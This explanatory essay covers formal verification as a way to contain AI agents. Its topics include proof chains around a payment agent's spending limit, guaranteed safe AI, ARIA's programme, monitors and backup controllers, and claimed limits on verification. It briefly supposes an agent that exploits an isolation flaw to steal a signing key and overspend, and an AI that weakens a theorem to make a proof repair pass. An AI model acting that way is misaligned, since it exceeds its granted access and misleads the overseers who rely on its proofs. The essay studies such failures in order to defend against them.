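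Developers can check assumptions about a component's environment by testing the surrounding code before release and adding run-time checks. Fonseca and colleagues built tests that duplicate messages, interrupt disk writes and cause other failures that operating systems allow. Together with their tests of specifications and tools, these detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Run-time checks can catch problems that testers didn't foresee. For example, Lean now offers a version of its kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, since it could accept a false theorem if it continued.

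Such a check often replaces a wrong answer with a crash. A crash is better for a proof checker, which somebody can run again, but it may be worse for a server. Nine of the 11 bugs in the servers' connecting code already caused crashes or hangs. Some assumptions are also hard for a program to check. A hardware fault that changes the value of `spent` could also affect the code that is supposed to notice the change.

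Engineers can handle later changes by repeating the proof for each new version. Lean's developers are doing this with con-leche, updating its proof as they simplify the official kernel. In *Verifying the Verifier*, Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues automate part of this work for an analyser in the Linux kernel. Like Astrée, the analyser calculates the range of values a program's variables can take. Their method generates the conditions for the analyser's soundness from its C code, so nobody has to rewrite them by hand after each change.

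Repeating a proof catches only changes that violate the specification. IronFleet's verifier accepted the version without duplicate detection because the specification didn't require it. If an AI agent repairs the proofs, someone also has to check that it hasn't weakened the theorem to make the repair easier.

Replacing a library, moving to a new chip or updating the operating system can break a proof's assumptions even if the verified code stays the same, so engineers need to recheck the assumptions after these changes as well. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases included an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, and bugs in that version could make Lean accept false results.

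## From proved components to claims about a whole AI system

A company that runs a payment agent wants to know how much money the agent could lose. A proof about one component isn't enough to determine this, since the action-layer theorem, for example, covers only effects that go through the layer. To prove a claim about the whole system, engineers have to connect several proofs so that each component guarantees what the next one assumes. Verification researchers call this *assume-guarantee reasoning*.

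### A chain of three proofs

Suppose again that the agent may spend no more than $100, and that money can leave the account only through one payment service. Isolation software separates the agent's programs from everything else on the machine. The action layer turns each approved request into a numbered order and signs it with a secret key. The payment service pays orders with a valid signature.

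| Component | What its proof assumes | What its proof guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The processor behaves as its mathematical model describes | Only the action layer can read the key or change the layer's memory |
| Action layer | Nothing else can change its memory | The orders it signs add up to at most $100 |
| Payment service | Only the action layer has the key, and nobody can forge a signature without it | It pays only orders that the layer signed, each at most once and for no more than the stated amount |

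Let `signed` be the total of all the orders the layer signs, and `paid` the money that leaves the account. The payment service's guarantee gives paid ≤ signed, and the layer's guarantee gives signed ≤ 100. Together they give

paid ≤ signed ≤ 100

whatever the model requests. Isolation supplies the assumption about the layer's memory and the one about who has the key. No component supplies the others, so they remain as conditions on the system claim: the processor matches its model, nobody can forge a signature, and money has no other way out of the account.

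Suppose nobody has proved the isolation software correct, and it has a flaw that lets the agent read the key. The agent signs an order for $5,000 and sends it straight to the payment service, which pays. Both remaining theorems are still true, because the layer signed no more than $100 of orders and the payment service's theorem never covered a stolen key. But together they no longer limit spending to anything below the account's balance.

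A chain can also break between two proved components. Suppose the layer enforces a limit of 10,000 cents, but the payment service reads the same numbers as dollars. The agent can then spend $10,000 instead of $100. Someone therefore has to write one component's guarantee and the next one's assumption in the same formal language and prove that the guarantee implies the assumption.

Components often rely on each other in both directions. Suppose the payment service's receipts don't say which order they refer to. The layer waits for a receipt before it sends another order, so it never has more than one order open if the receipts are accurate. But the service only guarantees accurate receipts if the layer never has more than one order open. These two conditional guarantees don't prove that the receipts are accurate or that only one order is open, because both would also be true if the layer had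 two orders open and the receipts were wrong. Induction over time solves this. At the start there are no orders or receipts, so the receipts are accurate and no more than one order is open. If each of these properties holds at the next step whenever the other has held so far, both always hold, because neither can fail first.

Long chains need very reliable links. If we are 95% sure of each of three links, we can be at least 85% sure of the whole chain. With 20 such links and independent doubts, the figure is only 36%.

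### How much harm the proofs cover

Even an unbroken chain covers only some of the ways an agent can do harm. Suppose that the three components account for 30% of the expected harm, meaning that this share would disappear if they worked perfectly. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. Perfect proofs would then remove at most 30%. More generally, if the proved components account for a share f of the harm and the proofs prevent a share p of that, the remaining share is

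1 − fp

If the expected harm is $10 million a year, at least $7 million remains, from failures such as paying the wrong Bob or giving customers false information. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 would save another $300,000, as would reducing that $7 million by about 4%.

The real reduction may be smaller because attackers adapt. If attackers cause all the harm in the 30% and shift half of it to a route the proofs don't cover, the proofs remove only 15%.

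The choice of component also matters. A fraudulent payment may require both a model misled by a malicious web page and a faulty check in the action layer. Fixing either would prevent the loss, so the loss counts towards both components' shares, and the shares of all the components can add up to more than 100%. This favors verifying components that many kinds of harm have to pass through, such as the action layer.

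Andrew Dickson, a critic of ambitious plans for verification, uses the Perseverance rover's Mars landing to show how verification can cover only part of a system's risk. Engineers used a verification tool to check the landing software. In one analysis of earlier Mars missions, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure. By that estimate, perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk, including hardware faults and the physical difficulty of landing.

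### Guarantees about effects in the world

Some researchers want to extend the chain into the physical world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Checking a proof also takes little computation. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust propose an action, if it also supplies a proof that the action follows their rules.

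Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks for a proof of safety before a machine can act. In one of their examples, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make its DNA and spreads the virus with drones. They would require a proof of safety at every stage, from the design software and the chips it runs on to the DNA synthesiser and the drones.

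They don't expect to prove much about neural networks, which look too messy inside. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof attached. Some of the properties they want to prove are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Others are much harder to specify. For example, they say that anyone who wants an AI system that never lies should run only versions that provably never lie, but a proof would need a definition of lying that nobody has.

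In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general scheme, *guaranteed safe AI*, with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The specification can allow for chance, so the proof might show that the probability of harm is at most ε.

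This limit applies to the real world only as far as the model does. Let δ be the largest gap between the probability that the model gives any event and the event's true probability when the system is running. Then

true probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm in a model of the world is at most ε = 0.0001% (one in a million), but the model's probabilities may be off by up to δ = 1 percentage point. The proof then guarantees only that the real probability of harm is at most just over 1%. A better proof can reduce ε, but the bound can't fall below 1% unless better knowledge of the world reduces δ.

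*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that verifiers can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error that a model's simplifications introduce, which would help to estimate δ. But an agent that plans with a model tends to choose actions that look good in the model, including some that look good only because the model is wrong. Yu (2026) warns in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to use. Errors in sensors, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions, and may persist when the model is updated with new data.

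### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's answer

Dickson doubts that anyone can build a good enough world model for the threats that matter most. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, we would have to simulate a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a body would also require data about its initial state. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would take more than a million petabytes. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because its effects depend on everyone who might read it.

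Omohundro answered that a DNA synthesiser doesn't have to predict what a virus will do. It could make only sequences that an authority has judged safe and digitally signed. The proof would then be about signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which engineers know how to describe precisely.

Omohundro also pointed out that we can prove limits on a system without simulating it. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, without friction. If x is its distance from the resting point and v its speed, the energy

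E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The first term can't be negative, so the distance can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. The ellipse for digital filters works in much the same way. One critic replied that complex minds built from neural networks are unlikely to have such simple invariants. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour is hard to predict, but argued that we can still put limits on it and prove that they stay within them.

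The signature proposal is a good solution for the synthesiser, but it replaces the claim that the machine never makes anything harmful with the claim that it never makes anything unsigned. The signing authority still has to recognise harmful sequences, which is the biological problem that Dickson raised. Tegmark and Omohundro's original scenario also included design software that produces only designs provably safe for humans, and signatures don't provide that guarantee.

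Two other objections concern what a specification leaves out. Omohundro suggested writing engineers' rules for safe bridges in Lean, so that anyone could check that a design follows them. A commenter objected that those rules are meant for honest engineers, and that someone could follow them all and still deliberately design a bridge that collapses. Another commenter asked how we could prove that a program won't harm other people's computers. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database, so the proof would need a model of every database the program could reach.

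Results since this 2024 exchange support part of each side's case. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and AI systems have now proved properties of Signal's code and more than a hundred libraries. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted it would help as much with models of the world. The new proofs don't remove that doubt, because they are about software running on processors whose rules people can write down exactly.

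### How ARIA changed its programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

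*Safeguarded AI*, by the programme's director, Ammann, explains two changes made by May 2026. AI had improved faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building verification tools. Countries had also become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Its applications now start with cybersecurity, partly because verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in an earlier US military programme. Those attacks were on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew.

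The programme still covers the physical world. It funds work on a common mathematical language for software, machines, chance events and neural networks, which could help engineers connect proofs about very different components. Ammann also describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, where guarantees cover how the three behave together. The monitor can hand control to the backup before the situation becomes dangerous.

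For example, suppose a tank must stay below 90 °C. The heater can raise the temperature by at most 2 °C between the monitor's checks, and by at most 1 °C more after the backup switches it off. The monitor hands control to the backup as soon as it reads 86 °C or more. The tank was below 86 °C at the previous check, so it is below 88 °C at the handover and stays below 89 °C afterwards. The argument holds whatever the main controller does, but it depends on the thermometer being accurate and the two heater limits being correct.

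One of Dickson's objections was that users can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one a proof describes. Ammann also treats this as an open problem. Before accepting a company's proof, a regulator needs good reason to believe that the proof describes the system the company actually runs. Cryptography and secure hardware may help, but the programme expects to need further research.

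### Two claimed limits on verification

Two recent arguments suggest that the difficulty is more fundamental. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that an AI system can't be both provably reliable and able to handle the full variety of the real world. Floridi defines the certainty C of a system as 1 minus its highest probability of error on any input. Its scope S is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of its inputs plus that of its outputs, where the Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The conjecture is that

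C × S ≤ k

for some constant k and every "sufficiently expressive" AI system.

Floridi hasn't proved this, and the formula has problems. He specifies in a footnote that k is less than 1, so a system whose inputs and outputs take 100 bits to describe must have a certainty below 1%. That would rule out useful guarantees for almost any system the conjecture covers. Kolmogorov complexity is also a poor measure of breadth. A very short program can list every possible text, so the set of all texts has low complexity, while an arbitrary list of a thousand texts may have much higher complexity.

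The informal idea is more plausible, but it needs a qualification. The verified core of lean-zip accepts any data and provably recovers the original after compression. This guarantee can cover an enormous range of inputs because the correct answer has a short definition. The obstacle to certainty seems to be the lack of such a definition, and many bounded components do have such a definition.

Floridi recommends building systems around verified cores, such as a car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. The car also shows why the links matter. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. The controller's proof might guarantee a stop whenever the network reports an obstacle at least that far away. If the network first detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, the proof will still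 be correct, but the car will be moving at almost 13 metres per second when it reaches them.

The second argument comes from Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. Let x encode an input, the AI system's output and a policy. Let P(x) mean that the output complies with the policy, and let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, there is no x for which the system can prove

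P(x) and K(x) > n

To see why, suppose such a proof existed. A program could search all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one of this form and print its x. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write. For large n, the whole program would be far shorter than n bits, so a short program would print an x that had been proved to have no short program, which is a contradiction.

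Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify every compliant case above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out proving that a case is both compliant and highly complex. Suppose a payment request is for $60 and includes a note of a million random digits. We can prove that it respects a $100 limit by reading the amount. We can't prove that no short program could produce the note, but we don't need to do that to check the limit.

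The same applies to any policy that a program can always check in finite time, and an action layer's rules should be checkable in this way. For each compliant request, the record of the check is a proof of compliance. Incompleteness does arise for some other policies, such as "every program the agent writes must eventually stop", but Turing's halting problem already shows that. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each output instead of relying on one verifier for everything. This is often sensible, but it wouldn't escape the claimed limit, because if the proof system contained no proof for some output, there would be none to attach.

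### Narrow proofs as security measures

Engineers can prove useful properties of bounded components even if both arguments are right, and two research agendas recommend doing so. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It recommends research on proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain it. It also says current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Tegmark is a leading advocate of provable safety, but he helped coordinate the writing and put his name to this cautious account of what proofs can do at present.

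The agenda treats verification as one of several layers of defence. One advantage it mentions is that guarantees about some modules leave people with less to control directly. If a proof covers the spending limit, for example, reviewers can concentrate on who receives the money. The agenda also recommends building systems from smaller verified parts, starting with the hardware.

*AI Security Priorities* adds reasons that apply particularly to agents. Agents may soon be too fast and numerous for people to watch most of what they do. A company could have a second AI model review the agents' actions, but models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes and fall for the same attacks. A proof doesn't share these weaknesses, although its specification might if a similar model wrote it.

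Another proposal is to build verified boundaries between the parts of a system that many agents work on. Engineers could then understand each part from its interface alone. Most programming environments don't enforce such boundaries, so this would require verified compilers or runtime systems. Verification may be easier for agents that AI companies use internally, because the company controls all the software and can inspect traffic that would have to stay hidden from a cloud provider.

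The experts who ranked formal verification ninth for importance left it out of their top ten for cost-effectiveness. A collection of trusted security tools and guidance came first on that list. Cheaper AI-written proofs could change their judgement of formal verification.

The greatest risk of narrow proofs may be how people respond to them. Floridi warns that companies create a moral hazard when they imply that a system is totally reliable, because users may stop looking for errors. In the earlier illustration, perfect proofs reduced expected harm from 100 to 70. Suppose the company advertises its agent as "formally verified", and its staff review fewer payments. If the remaining harm grows by half, it reaches 105, more than before the proofs. An increase of about 43% would cancel the benefit.
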